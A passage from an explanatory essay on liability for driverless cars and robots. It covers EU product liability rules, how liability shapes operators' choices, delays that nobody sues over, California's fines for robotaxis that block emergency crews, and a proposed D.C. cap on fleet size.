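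The pedestrian would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This would help the pedestrian in a case against two companies whose neural networks had reacted to each other.

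If both cars were defective, the pedestrian could claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and the two companies would then divide it between them. B could not reduce what it owed the pedestrian merely by showing that A's car had contributed. However, a company that only operates a robot does not count as its manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the robot. Claims against an operator like Bolt would depend mainly on national law.

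### How liability can make a company careful

Supporters of liability argue that it makes a company count harm to bystanders that its software would otherwise leave out. Suppose a car can save its operator 80 cents by advancing instead of waiting, but doing so adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an injury causing $200,000 of harm. The expected harm is $2, more than the 80 cents saved, so the car should wait.

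| What the operator expects to pay | Expected cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Advance |
| All of the harm | $2 | Wait |
| Half, because a rival pays the rest | $1 | Wait |
| Half, and only half of injured people succeed in claiming | 50 cents | Advance |

Full liability gives the operator the right incentive without a regulator having to inspect its planner. The last row shows how that incentive can weaken when two companies share the blame and victims have trouble proving their case. Better access to driving records would therefore help victims and also make cars more likely to wait.

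A shared rule for giving way would also make liability easier to establish. If both companies had agreed that the car nearer to a passing place backs up, the records would show which car broke the rule, and neither company could simply blame the other's unpredictable driving.

### Delays that nobody sues over

Delay and obstruction rarely lead to claims, which weakens this argument. A pedestrian who loses three seconds to a delivery robot, or a driver stuck behind two robotaxis for ten minutes, has lost far less than a lawsuit would cost. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for lost time or money without an injury or damaged property, and the European directive does not cover such losses on their own.

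A family may be unable to prove that a delay caused a death, even if the delay was serious. In the earlier ambulance example, each minute of delay raised a patient's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. If a robotaxi blocks the ambulance for two minutes and the patient dies, the family usually has to show that the delay was more likely than not the cause. An extra risk of 2 in 1,000 is far below that standard, so the family would lose. Nearly every other family in the same position would lose too, although across 1,000 such delays about two patients would have died because of the robotaxis.

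Making companies liable only for crashes could make obstruction worse, because it gives them another reason to have their cars stop in any uncertain situation.

Under a new state law, California will fine robotaxi companies whose cars block an emergency crew for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The fines start in 2028 and can reach $10,000 (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*). The law would have covered the Waymo that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut, but not a blockage of a few minutes like the one on Nueces Street in Austin, even if that had happened in California.

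In the ambulance example, each minute of delay causes $10,000 of expected harm, so the largest fine for half an hour of delay would cover about a thirtieth of the harm. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Speedway Media that a traffic fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

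That record will now include some of the delays that crash statistics miss, because California's DMV requires companies to report when their cars become immobilised. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size or where its cars may drive. Officials can impose a restriction like the freeway ban without proving that any particular patient was harmed.

A bill under consideration in Washington, D.C., would let robotaxis operate by 2028 but allow no more than 800 driverless cars across all companies, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. This preventive cap would stop rivals from crowding the streets with ever larger fleets, but the companies would then compete for shares of the 800, and a badly placed car could still block an ambulance.
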